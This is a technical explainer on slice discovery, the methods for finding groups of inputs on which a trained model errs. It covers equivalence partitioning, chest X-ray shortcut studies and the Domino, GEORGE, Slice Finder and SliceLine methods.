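# Slice discovery: finding the groups of inputs on which a model fails

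## From dividing inputs in advance to learning where a model fails

Slice discovery is a family of machine-learning techniques for finding error slices, which are groups of similar inputs on which a trained model's error rate is well above its overall rate. A slice is any subset of inputs that share a characteristic, such as photographs taken at night or X-rays of children. Some papers call it a subgroup, a subpopulation or a stratum. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, written by the developers of the slice discovery method Domino, illustrates why error slices matter with the example of a children's hospital, which should probably not use a diagnostic model that does worse on younger patients, whatever its average accuracy.

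Testing software group by group is older than machine learning. Testers of conventional programs divide the possible inputs into classes before running any tests, based on a written description of what the program must do. Slice discovery instead infers the groups from mistakes a model has already made.

### Equivalence partitioning

*Test Case Design*, a course text from the National University of Singapore, explains the older technique with a function called isValidMonth, which returns "true" if a whole number lies between 1 and 12. A 32-bit integer has more than four billion possible values, too many to test individually. Testing them all is also unnecessary, because the program handles its inputs in only a few distinct ways. If 233 gives a wrong result, 234 probably will too. The text derives three classes from the specification, which are numbers up to 0, numbers from 1 to 12, and numbers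 from 13 upwards. A tester can then run three tests using one value from each class, such as −5, 6 and 40.

This is equivalence partitioning. *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), bases it on the assumption that if one member of a class exposes a defect, every other member should do so too, so one test per class is enough. The classes must not overlap, and none may be empty. Coverage is the number of classes the tests exercise divided by the number the testers identified, so the three tests above reach 100%.

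The guidelines for airborne software, DO-178B/C, similarly define an equivalence class so that testing one representative value is equivalent to testing the others. In *Equivalence Class Testing*, a report for the US Navy, Cantone (2020) traces this idea to its mathematical source. Any relation between inputs that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive splits the whole set into non-overlapping subsets. For software, he proposes relating two inputs if they drive the program along the same code path.

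The assumption can fail even in a one-line program. Suppose the specification treats all values up to 10 alike, but the programmer writes "x = 10" instead of "x ≤ 10". The program then handles 10 correctly and 9 wrongly, even though both values belong to the same class. ISTQB uses this example to show why testers also test values on and beside the boundary of each class.

A real class can also consist of separate ranges of inputs. *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* (De Luca, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) describes a small automotive function that reads one 16-bit number and writes 1, 2 or 3. Inputs above 1,344 produce 1, inputs from 540 to 688 produce 2, and everything else produces 3, so the third class covers two separate ranges. The researchers recovered these classes from the compiled program because much automotive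 firmware has no up-to-date specification. They ran the program on symbols instead of numbers, collected the condition under which each path executes, and merged the paths with identical outputs. Twelve practitioners at the chip maker Micron told them that large input spaces and missing expected outputs make classes hard to define by hand.

### What ISO 26262 asks, and why a photograph does not fit

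ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades safety requirements by risk, from Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) A, the lowest, to D, the highest. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reproduces the 2011 edition's list of methods for deriving unit tests: analysis of requirements, generation and analysis of equivalence classes, analysis of boundary values, and error guessing. How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the ASIL. According to the software company Embitel, it strongly recommends equivalence classes for levels B to D. De Luca and colleagues call this a mandate for high-ASIL software, though the standard's tables grade methods as "recommended" or "highly recommended".

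All of this presupposes a specification. Salay and Czarnecki consider how one might specify a pedestrian in a camera image. "Two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, in a standing posture" is enough to identify a pedestrian, but it excludes a person in a wheelchair. "Less than eight feet tall" is true of practically every pedestrian, but also of many other things. The first condition also mentions legs and heads, which a program would have to find among the pixels and which nobody has completely defined either. A training set is no substitute for a specification, because it is finite and may be unrepresentative, whereas a specification covers every possible input. Salay and Czarnecki calculate that about half of the standard's testing methods, weighted by strength of recommendation, cannot be used without a specification. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated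 Driving* (2021) describes the same conflict between the view in the literature that perception is not fully specifiable and the implicit assumption in ISO 26262 that engineers can specify all functionality.

Engineers can still divide photographs by judgement. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, call each resulting group a believed equivalence class. Experts might group all images of straight roads in sunny weather because they believe a detector will find the vehicle in front in every one. They keep this belief as long as the detector gives the same result on all available test images in the class. If a test vehicle's detector then misses a white car ahead on a straight, sunny road with snow on the ground, the engineers can either change the detector until it gives the same result across the class again or split the class, for instance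 by adding a category for snow.

Each added category multiplies the number of combinations to test. With 50 categories of two values each, a test set that covers every combination needs at least 2⁵⁰ images, about a thousand trillion. Cheng and Yan therefore cover only the combinations of values for every pair of categories, which by their bound takes at most 4,900 images. But a detector can still behave differently on two images that agree in every category, because the categories include only the properties somebody thought of.

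### The reversed problem

A slice discovery method is an algorithm that looks for the missing categories in the failures themselves. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, and Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, state the problem in nearly the same way. The algorithm receives two things:

- a trained model f, which stays fixed during the search;
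- a set of labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) that the model did not learn from, where x is an input and y its correct label.

A slice discovery method returns one or more membership rules, which the papers call slicing functions. Each rule g gives 1 if an example belongs to the slice and 0 otherwise. In both papers, g depends on the label y as well as the input x, so it can sort a labelled test set but cannot be run directly on raw camera footage, which has no labels.

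The returned slices have to meet two demands: the model must have a high error rate on them, and each must be coherent, meaning that its members share one concept that a person can name. Yu and colleagues write the first demand as an inequality:

E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) | g(X, Y) = 1 ] > E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ] + ε

X is an input drawn at random from the population of interest, Y is its correct label, and f(X) is the model's output. The loss ℓ measures how bad that output is. In the simplest case, ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. E is the average over the population, and the vertical bar restricts that average to examples for which g gives 1. With the simple loss, the left side is the error rate inside the slice and the first term on the right is the overall error rate. The threshold ε is the smallest gap that the user considers worth reporting. With other losses, the inequality also applies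 to tasks where answers aren't simply right or wrong, such as drawing boxes around vehicles.

The overall figure is a poor guide. Suppose a vehicle detector runs on 1,000 road photographs, 40 of which show snow-covered roads.

| Photographs | Number | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow-covered roads | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| All other roads | 960 | 930 | 30 | 96.9% |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

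The detector is right on 95% of all the photographs but only 50% of those taken in snow. Snow photographs make up only 4% of the set, so they have little effect on overall accuracy. If the detector failed on all 40 of them, its overall accuracy would still be 93%. In the inequality, the error rate is 0.50 inside the slice and 0.05 overall, so the snow photographs count as an error slice for any ε below 0.45.

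Eyuboglu and colleagues compare the slice with the rest of the data instead of the whole dataset, and in their experiments they set the threshold at ten percentage points of accuracy. If a slice makes up a share p of the data, its gap to the overall error rate equals (1 − p) times its gap to the rest. For the snow photographs, p is 0.04, so the two gaps are nearly the same, at 45 and 46.9 points. For a slice that covers half the data, a ten-point gap to the rest is only a five-point gap to the overall rate, so the choice of baseline can determine whether the slice meets the threshold.

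A useful slice needs more than a high error rate. An algorithm could return the 50 wrong answers as its slice, with an error rate of 100%, and the engineer would learn nothing about snow or anything else. The inputs in a slice must therefore also form a coherent group. A physician can understand a group such as "chest X-rays without a chest drain" and collect more examples of it, as Eyuboglu and colleagues point out, but can't do the same with a set of unrelated mistakes.

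Slices also differ from the classes in an equivalence partition, because they may overlap and the model need not treat all the inputs in an error slice alike. Half of the snow photographs pass, so a tester who kept that slice as a test class and drew one photograph at random to represent it would see no failure half the time.

### Why the search uses held-out data

Modern neural networks fit their training examples almost perfectly, and Yu and colleagues explain that the few remaining mistakes carry little information about how the model will do on new inputs. If the detector above had 99.9% accuracy on 1,000 training photographs, the algorithm would have only one error to work with. On 1,000 photographs the detector had never seen, the algorithm has 50 errors to work with, and 20 of them involve snow.

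Even on held-out data, a group can have a high error rate by chance, because the inequality concerns averages over a whole population and the algorithm has only a sample. If the detector's true error rate on some kind of photograph is 5%, a group of five such photographs will contain two or more errors about 2% of the time, giving an apparent error rate of at least 40%. An algorithm that compares several thousand small groups will find dozens like this. Twenty errors in a group of 40 are too many to explain this way, but many candidate slices are far less clear-cut. One safeguard is a second held-out set. In their evaluation, Eyuboglu and colleagues had each method learn its membership rules on validation data and then apply them to separate test data.

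### From images to groups: embedding, clustering and mixtures

An algorithm that looks for groups of similar photographs needs a measure of similarity, and comparing raw pixels works badly. If a car moves slightly to the left, thousands of pixel values change even though the scene is otherwise the same. Most methods for images therefore start with an embedding, a list of numbers (often hundreds) that a neural network computes from the input. Similar inputs have embeddings that are close together, so photographs of snowy roads should lie near each other. The network may be the model under test or a separate one. Domino uses a network that embeds images and written phrases in the same space, so the phrases nearest to a slice can serve as its description.

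The clustering step groups nearby points. A common algorithm, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Every point ends up in exactly one group.

A Gaussian mixture is a softer version of clustering. It treats the points as a blend of several bell-shaped clouds, so that the density of points at a position z is

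p(z) = π₁ N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + πₘ N(z; μₘ, Σₘ)

where m is the number of clouds, N is the bell-shaped (Gaussian) density, μ is the centre of a cloud, Σ describes its width and orientation, and π is the share of all points that it accounts for. The fitting procedure adjusts these quantities until the blend matches the data well. Each point then has a degree of membership in every cloud. Suppose two equally large clouds on a line have their centres at 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1. A point at 1.5 belongs to the first with probability 0.88 and to the second with probability 0.12, whereas k-means with the same centres would assign it wholly to the first. These degrees let a method rank the members of a slice from most to least typical.

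Ordinary clustering ignores the model's mistakes, so it may group snowy roads with other winter scenes that the detector handles well. Domino's "error-aware" mixture uses the correct label and the model's prediction along with the embedding, which favours groups of inputs that have similar embeddings and are wrong in the same way.

An embedding can also be used to measure coherence. Yu and colleagues link each example to its k nearest neighbours in the embedding and count how many of those links stay inside the slice, on average per member. With k = 10, a slice whose members have all their neighbours inside it scores 10, while 40 photographs picked at random from 1,000 would score about 0.4. When they divided CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, by hair colour and sex, their measure rose with each narrower group, whereas the variance, a measure of spread, sometimes did not fall. Their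 algorithm searches for the slice of limited size with the highest weighted sum of total loss and internal links. The user sets the balance between high error and coherence by choosing the weight. Images that are close together in the embedding may still not share a concept that a person can name, because the network may place them together for reasons that no viewer would recognise.

### Precision and recall

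Researchers score a method against a ground-truth slice, an error slice they already know because they planted or annotated it. Suppose the 40 snow photographs are such a slice, and a method returns 30 photographs, 24 of which show snow. Precision is the share of the returned photographs that belong to the true slice, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Recall is the share of the true slice that the method returned, here 24 of 40, or 60%.

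Eyuboglu and colleagues define success by precision alone, requiring that for each ground-truth slice, at least one membership rule has a precision above a chosen threshold. In practice they measure precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that belong to the ground-truth slice. This suits an engineer who looks at ten pictures and tries to guess what they have in common, but it doesn't measure recall. A rule that picked out ten snow photographs and missed the other 30 would have a perfect score and a recall of 25%.

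## Chest X-rays: failures hidden inside a diagnosis

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients already in treatment, with the tube visible, and a network trained on them can score well by detecting the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have no drain yet. These patients most need the diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually benign.

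Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured this failure in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They call the general problem hidden stratification. A class contains unlabelled subsets, and a model can do badly on one of them with little effect on its overall score. An error slice can therefore lie entirely inside one diagnosis. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers both solid and subsolid tumours.

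### Measuring hidden stratification

To look for such subsets, an expert can list the subclasses that might matter and label the test images accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion, and they used it to test a hip fracture detector from the Royal Adelaide Hospital with an AUROC of 0.994. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The detector caught 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the test data, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone.

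They also used MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". A classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 on images with metal hardware and 0.76 on degenerative joint disease. The original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so some of the gap may come from incorrect labels. A list of subclasses, like hand-made categories for road photographs, also covers only what its author thinks of.

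In an error audit, a person looks through a model's mistakes for patterns. A radiologist reviewed the false alarms and missed cases of a classifier for CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients with labels for 14 conditions. Images without a chest drain were very common among the missed pneumothorax cases. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. AUROC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Positive predictive value, the share of the model's positive calls that are correct, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, so the overall AUROC mostly reflected the easier cases. An audit works only if somebody recognises the pattern, and a rare subset may contribute too few mistakes for anyone to notice.

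The researchers also tried an algorithm. For all test images of one class, they took the feature vectors that the classifier computes just before its final scores and grouped them with k-means, using two to five clusters. For each number of clusters, they considered only clusters of more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most. They then kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart.

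On pneumothorax, this simple procedure nearly reproduced the radiologist's finding. A drain appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The procedure failed on MURA, where hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%. Degenerative disease makes up 43% of the abnormal class, so most of those cases presumably fell into clusters that the procedure discarded. A drain is a distinct object that the classifier had a reason to detect, whereas degenerative disease has subtle signs and was poorly labeled.

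### Drains in later studies

*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) found the same shortcut with a newer slice discovery method on CXR14 and CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection from Stanford. The classifiers were more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the disease. The shortcut also explained much of a known gap in classifier performance between men and women. Among CheXpert images without pneumothorax, 23.0% of men's images and 14.7% of women's showed a drain. When the researchers balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the performance gap was no longer statistically significant.

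Larger pretrained networks haven't removed the problem. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight pretrained image encoders and concluded that classifiers built on them use chest tubes as a shortcut. In their data, tubes appeared in 74% of images with pneumothorax and 11% of those without. Tubes were most common, at 77%, in the quarter of cases with the smallest pneumothorax, where the disease is hardest to detect. Chest tubes remain a standard test case for repair methods, including the one in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026).

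The measured size of the gap varies, partly because drain labels are unreliable. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without on CXR14, a far smaller gap than in 2019. They used a different network, and for images without pneumothorax they relied on drain labels from another classifier. They inspected five images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Human labels also differ between studies. In the CXR14 sample that Olesen and colleagues used, fewer than half the pneumothorax cases had a drain, compared with 80% in the 2019 test set.

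### GEORGE: retraining on the clusters

The 2019 study used clusters only to find a failing subset. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, used them to train a better classifier. They cite the chest drain as motivation, though their experiments use other images. Their method, GEORGE, needs the ordinary class labels but no labels for subclasses:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way, by minimising its average loss.
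2. Run every training image through the classifier and record its features, the activations of the layer just before the output.
3. Reduce these features to one or two numbers per image. One option is UMAP, an algorithm that compresses data while keeping neighbouring points close together. The other is the "loss component", which measures how far an image lies to either side of the classifier's decision boundary.
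4. Cluster each class separately with a Gaussian mixture. GEORGE tries two to ten clusters and keeps the number with the best silhouette score, which is high when points are close to their own cluster and far from the next. With UMAP features, it then splits each cluster into five and keeps the pieces that score better on their own, because ordinary clustering often misses small groups.
5. Train a new classifier to do as well as possible on its worst cluster.

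The last step replaces the average loss with

max over c of (1/n_c) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where c is a cluster, n_c is the number of images in it, and the sum runs over those images. Suppose one cluster holds 800 images and another 200. A classifier with average losses of 0.1 and 0.6 on them has an overall average of 0.20, while one with losses of 0.2 and 0.35 has an overall average of 0.23. Ordinary training prefers the first classifier. GEORGE prefers the second, because its worst cluster has a loss of 0.35 instead of 0.6.

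Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four image sets with known subclasses:

- Waterbirds, where 95% of birds appear on the background typical of their kind;
- U-MNIST, handwritten digits with most of the 8s removed;
- ISIC, photographs of skin lesions;
- CelebA, the celebrity portraits, where the task is to recognise blond hair.

The table compares each badly served subclass with the cluster that matched it best.

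| Hidden subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST: digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Waterbirds: water birds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Waterbirds: land birds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| ISIC: benign lesions without a coloured patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| ISIC: benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| CelebA: blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |

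GEORGE reached these levels in every run for most subclasses, but in only 80% of runs for the 8s and 70% for the biopsy cases. The clusters usually captured most of the subclass along with many other images. For example, the cluster that contained the blond men was mostly images of women.

Retraining with the clusters helped even when they were impure. Accuracy on the worst subclass rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds, from 93.9% to 95.7% on U-MNIST and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Overall accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points. On CelebA, the same retraining with the true subclass labels reached 89.3%, so much of the remaining failure was due to poor clusters.

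The clusters also revealed part of the problem before any retraining. On Waterbirds, the original classifier was right on 97.3% of images overall but 76.8% of those in its worst cluster. Its accuracy on the worst true subclass was 63.3%, so the clusters understated the problem.

The skin lesions are the closest of the four to the chest X-ray case. About half the benign images show a brightly coloured patch beside the lesion, which makes them easy to classify. AUROC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 on benign lesions without a patch and 0.875 on those that needed a biopsy. The researchers had not planned to study the biopsy cases, but noticed them because GEORGE repeatedly split the images without patches into two clusters. In one of these, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with fewer than 7% in every other cluster.

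But retraining did not really improve performance on either group. Retraining with the true patch labels didn't help either, so Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are simply harder to classify. Even when an error slice is clearly identified, reweighting the training data may not be able to fix it.

### Medical slice discovery in 2026

Most tests of slice discovery rely on ground-truth slices. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) asked what it would find in ordinary hospital data. They trained a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on a version of CheXpert with 223,228 images and extensive patient records. They ran a simplified form of Domino that leaves out the correct labels and takes its embeddings from CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on images and captions.

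Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded traits such as age, sex and race. Part of that range comes from differences in the disease's prevalence, which varied from 8% to 61%. But sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model detects, does not depend on prevalence in this way, and it ranged from 10%, in a group consisting largely of men with a high body mass index, to 98%.

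The worst group is less informative than its accuracy suggests. The classifier called nearly everyone in it positive, so it caught 98% of the sick patients but cleared only 2% of the healthy ones. Bissoto and colleagues found no patient or image attribute that explained the group, which was defined by the classifier's high scores. Because the method clusters on predictions, it can return such a group without finding any property the images share.

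The second-worst group was easier to interpret, because many of its images showed pacemakers. The researchers retrained the classifier, adding only a label for whether each image belonged to this group. On pacemaker images, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of sick patients correctly detected and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain is tentative.

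Hospitals also hold written reports and scanner metadata that might make groups easier to find and name. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, add both to Domino. They turn the metadata into short sentences, embed the images and text with one medical network, concatenate the embeddings and run Domino's mixture model on the result.

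They planted three kinds of failure in classifiers for MIMIC-CXR, another large chest X-ray collection. One classifier learned to associate support devices with the absence of pneumothorax, the reverse of the natural shortcut. Another was trained on very few side views of enlarged hearts. The third was trained with wrong labels on 30% of its positive frontal images. The table gives mean precision-at-10 over 100 repetitions. The bottom row uses no clustering and gives the planted group's share of all the classifier's mistakes.

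| Input to the method | Device shortcut | Rare side view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Images and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Reports and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Images, reports and metadata | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| All mistakes, no clustering | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

More inputs did not reliably help. Metadata alone did best on the rare side view, but the metadata records the view, so the answer was already in the input. With wrong labels, clustering the images was no better than looking at all the mistakes together. The scores are also optimistic, because Liu and colleagues report the most precise of up to five slices, and an auditor who doesn't know the planted failure couldn't pick that slice.

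The text was more useful for explaining a slice. The method looks for words that appear more often in the records of the failing images than in those of correctly classified images of the same class. For the device shortcut, it consistently returned words such as "tube" and "line".

Many hospitals have the opposite problem, with little or no metadata at the point of use. CAPRA, a system presented by Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Metadata*, estimates the missing attributes from the image. It trains a predictor for each attribute, such as age group, sex or camera view, and corrects the predicted probabilities using a small set of images with known values. It can then group patients by the estimated attributes, which are already named. CAPRA can only find failures along the attributes its designers chose, so it would miss the drain shortcut unless drains were one of them.

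CAPRA's results on chest X-rays are mixed. On CheXpert, its groups matched the true camera projection for 70.5% of images, compared with 84.2% for ExMap, which clusters maps of the pixels that influenced the classifier. But CAPRA came closer to the true performance gap between groups, which was 6.3 points. Its groups showed a gap of 22.5 points, more than three times the true one, while ExMap's showed a gap of 63.1 points. On retinal and skin images, CAPRA matched the true groups much better than ExMap did.

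Li and colleagues also passed CAPRA's groups to five existing methods for training robust classifiers. Worst-group accuracy improved in 14 of 15 comparisons across the three kinds of image. The exception was the strongest method on CheXpert, whose accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5%.

### Does training erase the evidence?

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that any method that clusters embeddings can miss failures caused by nuisance variables. These are properties of an image that have no bearing on the diagnosis, such as sensor noise. Training encourages a network to ignore them, and if the embeddings no longer carry such a property, clustering cannot group images by it.

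Their alternative analyses the image signal without using the network. A Fourier transform breaks each X-ray into patterns of different fineness, from broad shading to sharp detail. The method averages the strength of the patterns at each level of fineness to produce a curve, then groups images whose curves have similar shapes. Blur lowers the fine end of the curve, and noise raises it.

The researchers trained classifiers for three conditions on CheXpert and tested them on three other collections. AUROC varied more between spectral groups than between random groups of the same sizes, sometimes nearly twice as much. For each test, the researchers pooled the images with unusual curves into one outlier group. This group's AUROC was lower than that of the whole test set in seven of nine cases, by as much as 0.209, and slightly higher in the other two. On CheXpert itself, the outliers' AUROC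 was not unusual.

For fluid around the lungs in CXR14, the AUROC was 0.645 in the worst spectral group and at least 0.824 in every group defined by age, sex or view. Halimi and colleagues chose that spectral group because it scored lowest, so chance probably explains some of the difference. They found no visible or demographic property that readily explained the differences between groups, so an engineer has a list of failing images but no concept to describe them.

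Sohoni and colleagues showed in 2020 that erasure cannot be complete. A classifier's answer depends only on its features. If two subsets of a class had the same distribution of features, the classifier would have the same error rate on both. So if the error rates differ, the feature distributions must differ too, and a larger gap in error rates requires a clearer separation between the distributions.

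That separation may still reveal little about why the model fails. Suppose noise hides the signs of disease, so that noisy X-rays of sick patients have features similar to those of X-rays of healthy patients. Clustering could find a group of missed cases, but it would mix the noisy images with cases the model missed for other reasons.

Something similar happened with the blond men in CelebA. When GEORGE clustered the images by the loss component, which Sohoni and colleagues call a crude way to pick out misclassified images, precision was only 0.14. Clustering embeddings from BiT, a general image network, raised precision to 0.93, and retraining on those clusters brought worst-subclass accuracy to 87.3%. On the other three datasets, however, BiT embeddings gave worse results than the classifier's own features, and they never produced a separate cluster for the 8s.

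Shortcuts are a poor test of the objection, because a classifier tends to preserve any feature it relies on. Olesen and colleagues clustered their classifiers' own features and found a second shortcut, in the diagnosis of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Among the disease-free images they checked, ECG cables appeared in 95% of those from the worst slice and 10% of those from the best. Like the 2019 result on drains, this shows that features can retain a visible object that is irrelevant to the disease, but not that they retain noise the classifier never used.

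Halimi and colleagues also direct their objection at Domino, but Domino uses a separate network that was not trained on the diagnosis in question. When Bissoto and colleagues clustered CLIP embeddings, the groups were more strongly associated with how the X-ray was taken, such as the camera view, than with patient attributes. Those factors are easy to see, though, and CLIP may still discard fine sensor noise.

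Earlier layers of a network might preserve such noise better. Pedersen and colleagues attached small classifiers to 17 points along the image encoder of MedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP. The classifiers' confidence showed patterns consistent with drains in late layers and with scanner noise in early ones. The scanner result is weak because one manufacturer's test images included only four cases of pneumothorax and carried a visible letter "R" that could act as a shortcut.

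The objection is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it may still hold for faint signal differences. Halimi and colleagues compared their method with random groups, metadata and two detectors of unusual images, but not with any method that clusters embeddings. Running both kinds of clustering on the same classifier would show whether the spectral groups contain failures that clustering the embeddings misses.

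## From census records to road scenes: slices defined by named attributes

Clustering can return a group of failures that nobody can describe, such as the X-rays with unusual frequency curves. A search through a table of records avoids this problem if it considers only slices defined by a short rule, such as "education = doctorate and sex = male", because the rule describes the slice.

### Slice Finder

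Chung, Kraska and colleagues built a tool of this kind, Slice Finder, which they described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018). They tried it on about 30,000 US census records, using a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured the model's mistakes by log loss, which for one record is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A model that always answers 50% has a log loss of 0.693.

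| Slice | Average log loss | Records | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 0.35 | 30,000 | |
| Men | 0.41 | 20,000 | 0.28 |
| Women | 0.22 | 10,000 | −0.29 |
| Professional occupations | 0.45 | 4,000 | 0.18 |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.44 | 5,000 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 0.49 | 1,600 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 0.56 | 400 | 0.33 |

The effect size compares a slice with the rest of the data:

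φ = √2 × (L₁ − L₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

L₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation of the individual losses in the slice, and L₂ and σ₂ are the same quantities for the rest of the data. An effect size of 1 means the averages differ by one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

For the slice of men, the rest of the data is the women, so the gap in average loss is 0.41 − 0.22 = 0.19. The effect size of 0.28 implies a typical standard deviation of about 0.68. The model's average loss is nearly twice as high for men as for women, but the gap is small compared with the differences between individuals. Professionals have a higher average loss than men but a smaller effect size, because they are compared with a group that includes most of the men. That group's average loss is about 0.33, so the gap is only 0.12.

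A large effect size in a small slice can be an accident, so Slice Finder also applies Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to differ in size and variance:

t = (L₁ − L₂) / √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of records in the slice and in the rest. If the standard deviation is 0.68 in both groups, t for the men is about 23, far above the 1.6 or so that a test at the 5% level requires. A slice of 20 records with the same gap would have a t of only about 1.25. Almost any gap is statistically significant in a large slice, so whether the slice is kept depends mostly on the effect size. The t-test matters more for small slices.

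The search proceeds by levels:

1. Slice Finder divides numeric columns into ranges and forms every slice that has a single condition, such as "sex = male".
2. It selects the slices whose effect size reaches a threshold T and tests them for significance, starting with the largest.
3. It returns the slices that pass. To each slice that failed either check, it adds one more condition, which gives the candidates for the next level.
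4. It stops once it has found the number of slices the user asked for.

Slice Finder never subdivides a slice it has already returned, which keeps the rules short and the groups large. With T set at 0.4, the first five slices on the census data were people living with a spouse (14,065 records, effect size 0.58), husbands (12,463 records, 0.52), wives (1,406 records, 0.46) and two small groups with capital gains of exactly 3,103 and 4,386. Nearly all the husbands and wives are also in the first slice, but Slice Finder returns them separately because it can't detect that two columns record the same fact.

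Chung and colleagues compared this search with two alternatives. K-means clusters of the records had an average effect size of around zero, so grouping similar people did not locate the model's mistakes. A decision tree trained to separate mistakes from correct answers did better, but its groups cannot overlap, and one of its top slices had four conditions and contained seven people. They also planted slices by flipping labels with 50% probability, and the level-by-level search recovered these more accurately than the tree.

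### Testing thousands of slices

A test at the 5% level wrongly flags a harmless slice one time in 20. With eight independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, and a slice search may run thousands of tests. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. In Slice Finder, that number is not fixed in advance, because the user can change T or ask for more slices during the search.

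Slice Finder therefore uses alpha-investing, which treats the permitted error rate as a budget. Each test uses some of the budget, and each significant result adds some back. This keeps the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen fraction of the expected number of all discoveries. Slice Finder commits its whole budget to each test because it assumes that real weaknesses tend to come early, when the slices are large. In the census experiment, this gave slightly more accurate results than Bonferroni or the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, another standard correction. However, each test checks only whether a slice is worse than the rest at all, not whether it is worse by T, so the true effect may be smaller than the measured one.

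The survey *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why such checks are needed with a loan model's results on 16 applicants. The model is right for all seven women but only six of the nine men. It does worst on men aged 30 to 50, with two right out of four. The difference between men and women could be due to chance, since three mistakes spread at random over the 16 applicants would all fall on men 15% of the time.

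Another way to deal with false alarms is to create candidates with no real effect and check how often they look as bad as the real candidates. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) applies this idea to failure audits of language models with a method called JANUS, which lacks the formal guarantees of the statistical decoy methods that inspired it.

### SliceLine: one score and a complete search

Slice Finder can miss the worst slices, because it stops early and doesn't look inside the slices it has returned. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, replaced its two requirements with a single score and searched for the slices that score highest:

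score(S) = α × (e_S / e − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / |S| − 1)

Here e_S is the average error in the slice, e the average error in the whole dataset, n the number of records and |S| the number in the slice. The first part raises the score of slices with high average error, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The weight α sets the balance between them, and the whole dataset always scores zero.

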